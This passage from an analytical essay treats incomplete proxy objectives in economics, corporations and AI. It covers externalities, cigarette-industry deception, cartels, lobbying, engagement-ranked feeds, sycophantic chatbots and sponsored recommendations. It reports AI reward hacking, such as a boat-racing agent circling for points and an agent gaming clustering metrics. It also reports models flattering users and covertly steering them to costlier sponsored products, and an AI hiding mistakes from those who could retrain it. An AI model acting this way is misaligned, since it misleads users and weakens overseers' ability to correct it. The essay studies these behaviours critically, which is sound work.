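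In other cases, it is best to offer no reward for what can be measured. Someone who hires a builder to remodel a kitchen can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care or the quality of their advice. Suppose the job is worthless without that care, and the builder will put in a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, any bonus for speed then makes the builder focus only on speed and ruins the job. They think this helps to explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly argue that developers of self-driving cars may have to keep the reward for speed weak so that a less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers has any effect.

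### When the loss has no limit

In the table, even complete neglect of $y$ leaves welfare above zero, because $\sqrt{y}$ can't be negative. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens without this protection. In its model, people care about many attributes of the world, such as clean air and free time, but a robot's instructions mention only some of them. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its instructions ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in its instructions, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

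How much harm this does depends on how low the minimum is. Suppose welfare in the worked example is $\ln x + \ln y$ instead of the sum of square roots. An even split now gives 3.22. Cutting $y$ to 0.01 lowers welfare to −2.30, cutting it to 0.0001 lowers welfare to −6.91, and welfare keeps falling without limit as $y$ approaches zero. A manager who cares only about sales behaves the same under either formula, but people suffer more from the neglect under the logarithmic one. The square roots might suit a case where $y$ is the comfort of an office, and the logarithms a case where $y$ is the cooling of a nuclear reactor.

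Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy leads to unlimited losses of this kind under the following assumptions:

- People want more of every attribute, but limited resources mean that raising one eventually requires lowering another.
- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and never changes.
- The robot keeps going until it has pushed the proxy as high as it can go.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of welfare $u$, the states that are possible by these resource limits and at least as good as $u$ form a closed and bounded set.)
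- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh any gain in the others.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, and the paper's main example does not show that assumption's full effect. The example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A feed that maximises only revenue and engagement scores about 7.07 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. That loses 29 per cent of the possible welfare, the same share as in the bottom row of the table. The loss is no larger because, under this limit, pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not increase revenue or engagement.

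In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of the feed, welfare rises at first and falls only later. Maly suggested that the pursuit of corporate profit also raised welfare before reducing it. His history is debatable, but the mathematics shows that this pattern is possible. Years of good results from a proxy are therefore weak evidence that it will still work when a more powerful company or AI system pursues it.

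Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) focus on this point about power in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They note that most of the reward hacking in earlier research is benign. They set out conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes causes a catastrophe. In one of their examples, an incompetent coding agent maintaining the software for an electricity grid could do little damage because it would struggle to get a single change accepted. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

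They say that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods of AI development produce. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the results apply to the systems trained on those objectives. The proof assumes an agent that maximises its score with thorough knowledge of its surroundings. No company comes close to that, and a trained system can learn to pursue something other than the score that trained it, as the CoinRun experiment showed.

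### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare trying to fix a proxy by including everything people care about to writing a complete contract, which would specify what each party gets for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have long thought this impossible in practice. People cannot foresee every situation, it costs too much to write down all those they can, and courts cannot enforce terms they have no way of checking. Even a simple order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

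Designers of AI objectives face the same obstacles. OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The program instead learned to score highly by circling around the targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think developers should routinely expect such gaps between what they reward and what they want, as people who draft contracts do.

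People can work under incomplete contracts because unwritten norms also bind them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone for each box they carry across a room. A vase later appears in the room, and the contract doesn't mention it. A human worker walks around the vase anyway, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same instructions ignores the vase and may knock it over. Programming the robot never to break anything would not solve the problem, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently enough to justify breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that AI systems will need to work out what the norms around them require in each case.

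Language models have since made part of this easier, because they can usually explain why the worker should walk around the vase. But a model that can explain this norm may still not follow it, especially if its training rewarded only the number of boxes. Companies have a similar problem, as Alexander argued about Facebook.

Another weakness in the comparison between contracts and AI objectives is that a human worker has interests of her own, so a contract has to give her a reason to serve someone else's. An AI system, at least in principle, starts with whatever goal its designers give it, and a conflict arises only if they specify that goal badly. Corporations fit neither description well, because their founders usually set them up to serve the founders' own interests, and the public imposes its terms on them mostly through the law.

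### When a proxy stays safe

A proxy doesn't have to match human welfare exactly to be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple guarantee. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the true value of a course of action $\pi$, and $G_S(\pi)$ its value according to the proxy. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any available course of action. If $\pi_H$ is the truly best action and $\pi_S$ is the one the proxy ranks highest, then

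$$G_H(\pi_H) \le G_S(\pi_H) + \varepsilon \le G_S(\pi_S) + \varepsilon \le G_H(\pi_S) + 2\varepsilon$$

If a proxy's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every available action, choosing the action with the highest proxy score loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in true value compared with the best action. The loss is greatest when the proxy undervalues the best action by $\varepsilon$ and overvalues the chosen one by the same amount. This limit holds only if the error is also small for actions nobody has tried. A developer or board that has tested a proxy on familiar cases knows only that the error is small in those cases, and searching hard for higher scores tends to lead to unfamiliar ones.

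Without that guarantee, people can directly protect what the proxy omits. If a law in the worked example requires at least four units of effort on safety, a manager who cares only about sales will choose $x = 6$ and $y = 4$. Welfare is then 4.45, almost the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the robot must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy also increases welfare. But someone has to know what to protect and be able to check it, and nobody in the example could measure $y$. A rough check may be enough, since an inspector who can't say exactly how safe a factory is can still see that its fire doors are locked.

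Adding more measures to the proxy can help, but it does not remove conflicts between them. After the AI agent in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* made groups with only one member each, the researchers limited the number of levels in the hierarchy and added a measure of how usable the groups were. None of their 15 runs met all three targets, and they concluded that the targets conflicted. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest instead giving one person the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with steadier pay. For example, a company could pay its sales staff commission and its safety inspectors a salary.

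Another approach is to give the agent a stake in the long-term result, which economists call selling the firm to the agent. A mechanic who owns the repair shop has more reason to be honest than one who earns a fee per repair, because the owner loses money when customers stop coming back. But ownership only makes owners care about costs that eventually reach the business. Ownership would not help people downstream of a polluting factory who never buy from it and cannot sue.

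Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that even an incomplete proxy can produce steady gains if people regularly replace it with one that covers whatever matters most to them at the time. For this to work, the robot must sacrifice something the proxy omits only when doing so raises the proxy's value, change the world slowly enough for people to react, and leave them free to change its instructions. A company that lobbies to weaken the rules it works under violates the last condition, as would an AI system that hid its mistakes from the people who could retrain it.

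## When corporate profit serves the public and when it does not

Profit is a better proxy for human welfare than most, because in a well-behaved market a company can earn it only by doing somebody some good. Suppose a bakery sells a loaf for £3 to a customer who would have paid £4. The flour, labour and oven time cost £2.50, which is about what other businesses would have paid for them. The bakery makes 50p, the customer gains £1 and nobody else loses anything, so the sale does £1.50 worth of good, which is more than the profit. If nobody would pay more than £2, the bakery would lose money on the loaf, as it should, because the flour and labour are worth more to someone else.

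### The case for profit

In *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) gave the best-known defence of companies that pursue only profit. He argued that a manager works for the shareholders. In his view, if she spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires, or holds prices down to help the government fight inflation, she is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or staff. Friedman likened this to taxation without representation, because nobody elected her to raise the money or decide how to use it. He also doubted that running a company gives a manager the expertise to fight inflation.

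Friedman holds that managers must still follow society's basic rules, both in law and in ethical custom. Elrick and Thies, who object to reducing his view to a headline, quote his 1962 version, in which he requires "open and free competition without deception or fraud".

Friedman's essay is mostly about who should make decisions for the public. Economic theory offers a separate argument about results. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved the modern version of it, the first welfare theorem. It gives conditions under which a market is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of work and goods could make one person better off without making someone else worse off:

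- Everything people care about has a price, so nobody can help or harm anyone else except through trade.
- Buyers know what they are getting.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to affect prices.
- However much people have, they would like a little more of something.

The proof is short. Let $p$ stand for the prices, $x_i$ for the goods that person $i$ consumes, $\omega$ for the goods that exist at the start, and $y_j$ for firm $j$'s production plan, with outputs counted as positive and inputs as negative. Suppose some other arrangement, $x_i'$ and $y_j'$, would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person could not have afforded the new goods at the going prices, or they would have bought them already. Nobody else's new goods can be cheaper than their old ones, or they too could have done better. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total:

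$$\sum_i p\cdot x_i' > \sum_i p\cdot x_i = p\cdot\omega + \sum_j p\cdot y_j \ge p\cdot\omega + \sum_j p\cdot y_j'$$

The equals sign holds because people spend all their income, which includes the firms' profits. The last step holds because each firm has already chosen its most profitable plan. An arrangement that was better for everyone would therefore require people to consume goods worth more than everything available, which is impossible.

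The last step depends on firms maximising profit. In this imaginary economy, a manager who sacrifices profit to help the public may well leave it worse off. But efficiency is a low standard. A market in which one person owns all the food and everyone else starves can be efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owner with less. Real companies also respond to what people can pay. A drug company may develop a treatment for baldness before one for malaria because bald men in rich countries have more money, even though malaria patients need treatment far more.

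The theorem describes an economy that nobody has ever seen. For evidence about a real one, defenders of profit often cite the economist William Nordhaus, who in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to the innovators. Using US data from 1948 to 2001, he put their share at about 2.2 per cent. Most of the rest went to consumers. He estimated that innovators at first capture about 7 per cent of the value they create, and that competition then wears this profit away by about 20 per cent a year, while the public keeps the benefit. If the benefit lasts for ever and we discount the future at 9 per cent a year, for example, those two numbers give

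$$0.07 \times \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.20} \approx 0.022$$

This is an impressive result for a system that runs on self-interest, though Nordhaus inferred it from national figures on productivity and profits instead of tracing particular inventions. Governments and universities paid for some of the underlying research. The method also counts more efficient cigarette production as a benefit to smokers. The result is also awkward for defenders of profit, because if innovators keep only 2 per cent of the value they create, profit gives companies much too little reason to develop things that would help many people.

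### Costs that fall on other people

Now suppose smoke from the bakery's oven does £2 of harm to the neighbours for each loaf. The bakery still makes 50p and the customer still gains £1, but the sale leaves people 50p worse off overall. Economists call this harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in the price.

Coal-fired electricity is a well-documented example. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated that air pollution from US coal-fired power stations did about $53 billion of damage in 2002, not counting climate change. That was 2.2 times the industry's value added, which is what an industry earns from its output minus what it pays for inputs other than labour, land and capital. They used a computer model to simulate adding one ton of a pollutant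 at one place, follow it through the air, and calculate the extra deaths, illness and damage to crops, buildings and views. They repeated this for six pollutants and 10,000 sources, and multiplied each result by the actual emissions.

Most of the damage came from sulphur dioxide, which turns into fine particles that people breathe, and early deaths made up 94 per cent of it. The total damage came to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, when households were paying an average of 8.4 cents.

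A power company could do this without lying or breaking the law. The government had capped sulphur dioxide emissions and given companies tradable permits, almost all of them free. But at most plants, an extra ton caused more dollars of damage than a permit cost on the market. Muller and colleagues calculated that an efficient cap would have prevented about $30 billion of damage a year and raised the cost of pollution control only slightly. Friedman's conditions do not rule out this kind of harm, because he expected governments to deal with pollution, and here the government had only partly done so.

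### Hidden information

A customer who thinks a loaf is worth £4 may be wrong. If the flour is contaminated and only the baker knows, the baker makes the same 50p profit and the bread injures the customer. Competition can make this worse, because clean flour costs the baker more and the loaf looks the same.

Cigarette companies exploited this kind of ignorance for decades. In January 1954, most of the big American companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they claimed there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer and promised to cooperate with public health authorities. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She also found that they had sold low-tar cigarettes as a healthier choice while knowing that smokers make up for the lost nicotine, for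 example by inhaling more deeply. This deception was profitable because it kept the customers who were most worried about their health and might otherwise have quit.

Expert advice does not always protect buyers. Patients took OxyContin on their doctors' advice, but in 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to falsely marketing the drug as less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers.

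These companies broke Friedman's rule against deception, so their conduct does not refute him. But the desire for profit is also a reason to break the rule. If a lie earns £100 million and carries a one in ten chance of a £500 million fine, a company that cares only about money will tell it.

### Market power

If the bakery has no competitors, it can charge £3.90. The customer who values the loaf at £4 still buys it and has 90p less to spend on other things, but the bakery has 90p more, so this only transfers money from the customer to the bakery. The waste comes from people who would have paid £3 and now go without, even though a loaf costs only £2.50 to make.

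The same company can serve its customers or exploit them, depending on how much competition it faces. Farmers add lysine, an amino acid, to animal feed. A few Asian companies made nearly all of it until 1991, when Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American company, opened a very large plant and started a price war that roughly halved the price. ADM then secretly met its rivals to agree on prices and sales, and the price rose by about 70 per cent within a year. In FBI recordings of the meetings, an ADM executive repeated a saying from within the company that its competitors were its friends and its customers were the enemy. In 1996 ADM pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $100 million, which also covered its part in a citric acid cartel. ADM was presumably seeking profit throughout, but farmers benefited only while it competed with its rivals.

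Some market power is useful. A patent lets an inventor charge more than a competitive price for a time, and many companies would not pay for the research otherwise. The higher price keeps some people from buying the invention at first, but the public gets it sooner. A price-fixing cartel also raises prices, but it gives the public no comparable benefit.

### Influence over the rules

Governments can correct all these failures by taxing smoke, requiring warnings or breaking up cartels. The welfare theorem takes the rules of the market as given, but companies can spend money to change them. Suppose a rule would cost one industry £1 billion and save fifty million people £40 each. The public would gain twice what the industry would lose, but the industry has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save £40.

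ExxonMobil's record on climate change shows how a company can know about a harm and still publicly dispute the case for acting on it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts that the company's own scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with what later happened. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. On average, the forecasts predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to the actual rate, and they were at least as good as independent academic and government forecasts. Meanwhile, the company's newspaper advertisements stressed how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

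Supran and colleagues tested what the company knew, not how much its public statements delayed climate laws. That effect is much harder to establish, because voters who drive and heat their homes also dislike paying more for fuel. Still, companies evidently think such efforts are worth the money. A 2023 Bloomberg report, carried by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, described intense corporate lobbying against a US rule that would have made listed companies disclose their emissions.

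Lobbying weakens Friedman's case more than a single fraud does. He wanted companies to make money and elected governments to look after everything else. He can't rely on that division of labour if companies use their money to decide what governments do. He could reply that governments should have less power to grant favours. That might mean fewer subsidies for companies, but it would also leave governments less able to stop pollution.

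### Harm across the whole economy

People remember the cigarette companies and ADM for their misconduct, so we can't infer from their histories how companies usually behave. Judging that requires estimates that cover both good and bad companies.

Muller and colleagues applied the calculation they used for coal to the whole US market economy. They estimated that air pollution did $184 billion of damage in 2002, a little under 2 per cent of that year's GDP of $10.5 trillion (Conversable Economist, *Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S*, 2011). Utilities caused a third of this damage, equal to 34 per cent of their value added. Damage equalled 38 per cent of value added in agriculture and forestry, 10 per cent in transport, 1 per cent in manufacturing, and close to zero in finance. Only seven of 820 industries clearly did more damage than they added in value.

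The results depend heavily on how much one values a death. Muller and colleagues started from $6 million for an average worker, with less for older people, who have fewer years to lose. They also tried $2 million and $10 million:

| Industry | Damage in 2002 ($ billion) | Damage ÷ value added, at $2m | At $6m | At $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | 4.9 | 2.31 | 6.72 | 11.01 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 1.64 | 4.69 | 7.63 |
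| Coal-fired electricity | 53.4 | 0.78 | 2.20 | 3.63 |
| Livestock | 14.8 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Oil refining | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Trucking | 9.2 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

At the lowest value, the damage from coal-fired electricity no longer exceeds its value added. If every death counts the same regardless of age, the ratio of damage to value added rises to 5.6. The industries' ranking hardly changes, so we can be more confident about which industries do the most harm for their size than about how much harm they do.

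People may still be better off with an industry whose ratio is above one, because value added counts only what customers pay. For sewage treatment, that may be far less than the value of living in a city without cholera. Public bodies also run most American sewage plants, so not all of this harm comes from the pursuit of profit. The figures are also old, and American power stations have since cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90%, partly because of cheap gas and tighter rules.

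Carbon dioxide has proved harder to cut. *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages* (Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer, 2023) values the damage from each company's direct emissions at $190 a ton, the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the harm that one more ton does. Across 14,879 listed companies in 2019, the damage averaged about 44 per cent of operating profit worldwide and 18.5 per cent in the United States.

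A typical company does much less damage than those averages suggest. The median was 3.6 per cent of profit, according to the University of Mannheim (2023), where Breuer worked. The figure was 0.1 per cent at the tenth percentile and 85.8 per cent at the ninetieth. Four industries (utilities, materials, energy and transport) caused 89 per cent of the total damage. Some of the spread arises because a company that barely breaks even can have a very high ratio of damage to profit without polluting much. When Greenstone and colleagues gave more weight to companies with larger profits, the global average fell to 34.2 per cent. Their data are also weak, because only 31 per cent of the companies reported their own emissions and a data firm estimated the rest.

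Greenstone and colleagues warn that companies would not necessarily lose 44 per cent of their profit if they had to pay for their emissions, since they would pass some of the cost on to customers and workers, and some already pay for part of their emissions. Leuz told Fortune (2023) that it would be wrong to blame only the companies, because nobody can divide responsibility between them and the people who buy from them. The economist Paul Romer gave the Associated Press (2023) an example from his own move from New York to Boston. The removal van's emissions counted against the moving company, but the emissions from driving some of his books there himself did not. Romer's point was that if the company were put out of business, he would just drive everything himself.

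Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2025), in *Carbon Burden*, added up future emissions instead of taking a single year. They define a company's carbon burden as

$$\text{carbon burden} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} \frac{C_\tau \times SCC_\tau}{(1+\rho)^{\tau}}$$

where $C_\tau$ is its expected emissions $\tau$ years from now, $SCC_\tau$ is the harm per ton in that year, and $\rho$ is the discount rate, which they set at 2 per cent. For the United States as a whole the burden came to $87 trillion at the end of 2023, or 131 per cent of the value of all corporate shares.

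This comparison assigns virtually all American emissions to companies, including the exhaust from family cars. When Pástor and colleagues counted only each firm's direct emissions, the burden exceeded market value for 13 per cent of firms and was less than a twentieth of market value for 55 per cent. A typical utility had a burden seven times its market value, while a typical financial firm's was one hundredth of its market value. Adding indirect emissions raises the share of firms whose burden exceeds their market value to 77 per cent. But the same ton can then count against an oil company, a car maker and the bank that lends to both, so the larger number is a poor guide to how much harm each one does.

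None of these studies compares damage with everything that companies do for people. In the bakery example, profit was a third of the total gain, so damage worth 44 per cent of profit would have cancelled about 15 per cent of that gain. Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 per cent doesn't show that the true fraction is far below 15 per cent, because it covers profits from innovation, and most of a power station's profit comes from established methods.

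Estimates of market power show a similar concentration. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average US company charged 21 per cent more than the cost of producing one more unit in 1980, and 61 per cent more in recent years. Companies that already charged the highest markups drove most of the rise, and the median markup hardly changed. Other economists dispute the size of the rise because it depends on which costs are included. High markups also don't always mean high profits, since a software company can charge far more than the cost of one more copy and still struggle to pay for writing the program.

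### What shareholders want

Shareholders are also members of the public. They breathe the same air as everyone else, and many of them care about other people. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) therefore argue that a company can fail its shareholders by maximizing their wealth.

Friedman thought a company should make money and let its shareholders give it to good causes if they wish. This works when repairing the harm a company does costs no more than preventing it. But suppose a £1 million filter would stop a factory from polluting a river, and the pollution would cost £5 million to clean up. Shareholders who want a clean river are then much better off if the factory buys the filter. Hart and Zingales describe such harm as inseparable from production and want shareholders to vote on how companies handle it.

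A simple model shows why small shareholders might vote for the filter. Let $c$ be its cost, $h$ the harm it prevents, $s$ the fraction of the company that a shareholder owns, and $\lambda$ how much she values a pound for someone else compared with a pound for herself. If hers is the deciding vote, she should support the filter when

$$\lambda\,[h-(1-s)c] > s\,c$$

The left side is the benefit to everyone else minus the cost to the other shareholders, all weighted by how much she cares about other people. The right side is her own loss. A sole owner of the factory will buy the filter only if she values a pound to someone else at more than 20p of her own money. Someone who owns a thousandth of it will vote for the filter if she values that pound at more than a fortieth of a penny. Dispersed ownership can therefore lead a company to give more weight to other people's interests, provided that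 someone consults the owners.

Usually nobody does, and selling shares works differently from voting. Suppose a bidder plans to scrap the filter and offers slightly more than the current share price. Each small shareholder knows that her choice won't decide whether the takeover succeeds, so she might as well take the money. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

Friedman had already objected to shareholder campaigns on social issues because he thought some shareholders were making others contribute against their will. A majority vote doesn't remove that objection, although an investor who dislikes the result can usually sell. Another difficulty is practical: many people own shares through pension and index funds that vote on their behalf. Hart and Zingales want fund managers to follow their investors' preferences, but the managers would first have to find out what those are.

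A more serious problem is that competitors may cause the same harm if the company stops. In slides from 2019, Zingales asks whether Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns even if this makes it less valuable. If its customers buy the same guns from another store, the shareholders lose money and nobody is safer. Hart and Zingales's argument is strongest where a company can prevent harm without a competitor causing it instead, as with the filter or with an oil company that burns off unwanted gas.

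Even a company that perfectly served its shareholders' wishes would help outsiders only as much as the shareholders cared about them. People who own a lot of shares are richer than average, and many live far from the company's factories. Shareholder welfare is therefore an imperfect proxy for human welfare, though a better one than market value. For most companies, pursuing shareholder welfare instead of market value would also make little difference to carbon emissions. Pástor and colleagues note that the two goals conflict most when the harm is large compared with the company's market value. On their figures for direct emissions, this is common among utilities and energy companies and rare elsewhere.

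### How far the harm depends on the industry

The damage from air pollution and carbon depends heavily on the industry, but companies in the same industry also differ a great deal. In the energy sector, carbon damage ranges from 4.5 per cent of profit at the tenth percentile to 383 per cent at the ninetieth. Even among diesel railways, which all do much the same thing, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025) report a range from 14.7 to 31 per cent in *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?* They calculate that emissions would fall by 70 per cent if every company above its industry's median came down to the median. That is probably too optimistic, since a utility that burns coal cannot simply switch to hydropower, but it suggests that many companies could do less harm and stay in business.

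An industry's pollution is a poor predictor of its other failures. Banks and software companies score close to zero in Muller and colleagues' pollution accounts, but a bank can sell a pension that its customers do not understand, and a software company can make it hard for customers to switch to a competitor. Hidden information matters most where buyers cannot judge a product even after using it, as with medicines and financial advice, and market power matters most where new competitors find it hard to enter. A bakery in a busy town has little scope to exploit either, because customers can taste the bread and walk to another shop.

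Influence over the rules is probably the most general of the four failures, because companies in every industry face rules they would pay to change. Almost any company could therefore gain by harming someone, but that does not show how much harm it does. In the sectors that do most of the measured damage, profit is a poor guide to whether a company makes people's lives better. But for the median listed company, carbon damage is less than 4 per cent of profit, and nobody has comparable figures for how much it gains from deceiving its customers or lobbying its government.

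## AI systems that serve their company rather than their users

An AI system can do what its company wants and still harm people. Suppose a travel site's assistant recommends a £580 flight over an equally good one for £300, because the first airline pays the site a 10 per cent commission and the second pays nothing. The site gains £58, the user pays £280 more, and the airline keeps most of the difference. If the same assistant writes a glowing fake review for a hotel owner, it satisfies both the user and the company but harms travellers who believe the review. An assistant that put its users first would recommend the cheaper flight but could still write the fake review.

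### Feeds that rank by engagement

In 2023 Twitter (now X) chose what to show people by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as replying to a tweet, reposting it or staying on it for at least two minutes. In the company's experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined whether Twitter's ranking also served users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the top ten tweets the ranking program had picked for each person. They also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. This comparison helps separate the effect of the ranking from that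 of people's own choices, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets either way.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because Twitter wants them to come back. The ranking made them slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

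When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users slightly preferred the ranked set overall (by 0.06 standard deviations). They preferred the chronological set only for political tweets (by 0.18). The company therefore got more of users' time without leaving them clearly worse off overall, but people on the other political side, who had no say in the feed, were the target of more hostility.

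Giving users what they say they want would not automatically help those outsiders. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in each person's feed by that person's stated preferences. This made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply, which suggests that a feed could treat outsiders better while still showing users roughly what they want.

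This study tested a working product with real users, but it covered a single moment, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects may not last. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. According to Milli and colleagues, this had no significant effect on political animosity, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Both results could be right, since a tweet can annoy someone briefly without changing how they feel about the other party weeks or months later.

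Researchers disagree about what the Facebook and Instagram result means. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and newspapers may learn to write them, and people with chronological feeds will then read those posts too. An experiment that changes only some people's feeds can't detect this effect. The experiment could therefore have missed a large effect, but that isn't evidence that there was one. Russell's claim that feeds change users to make them more predictable requires lasting changes. Milli and colleagues did not test for lasting changes, and Guess and colleagues looked for one but did not find it.

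### Flattery

Chatbots often tell people that they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 publicly used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. Because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, even a fair judge would have seemed slightly too lenient, but would be unlikely to overturn half the verdicts.

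In an experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers set one version to flatter users about as much as commercial systems do, and another not to flatter them. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among people who only imagined a conflict and read a single reply. Telling them the reply came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference.

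The user may lose a friend, and the other person in the quarrel may miss out on an apology without ever having used the chatbot. The company benefits, because participants rated the flattering answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the quality of the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher, and the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

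Training that rewards the answers people prefer will therefore tend to reward flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it. People's preference for flattery gives developers a reason to tolerate it, but doesn't show that any developer chose it. The experiments measured only what people intended to do straight after one conversation, so they don't show how many apologies were never made, or whether people get tired of a chatbot that always agrees with them.

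### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to favour someone other than the user. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he found combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling". According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and $8-a-month plans. The company promised to label the advertisements and keep them separate from the answers. Published experiments on chatbot advertising mostly examine what could happen if a company let sponsors influence the answers.

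The company's interests and the user's partly overlap. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which advertising makes a chatbot's help less useful, but a more capable chatbot makes the advertising more valuable. A company in that position has a reason to keep its assistant good, but that reason is weak when users can't tell that an answer has become worse.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether people can tell when a product is being promoted to them. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they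 named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| How the study promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
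| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but when the chatbot argued for them, people chose them nearly three times as often as on the search page. Labeling the books as sponsored lowered that rate slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. A company could therefore label every advertisement, as OpenAI promised to, and still steer people if its chatbot argued for the products.

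The participants don't seem to have lost much. When the researchers offered them a dollar in place of the book, people in every group kept the book about equally often. After learning which books were sponsored, only about 5 per cent of those the chatbot had tried to persuade switched to the dollar. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the others, and someone persuaded to pick one may well enjoy it.

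In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor.

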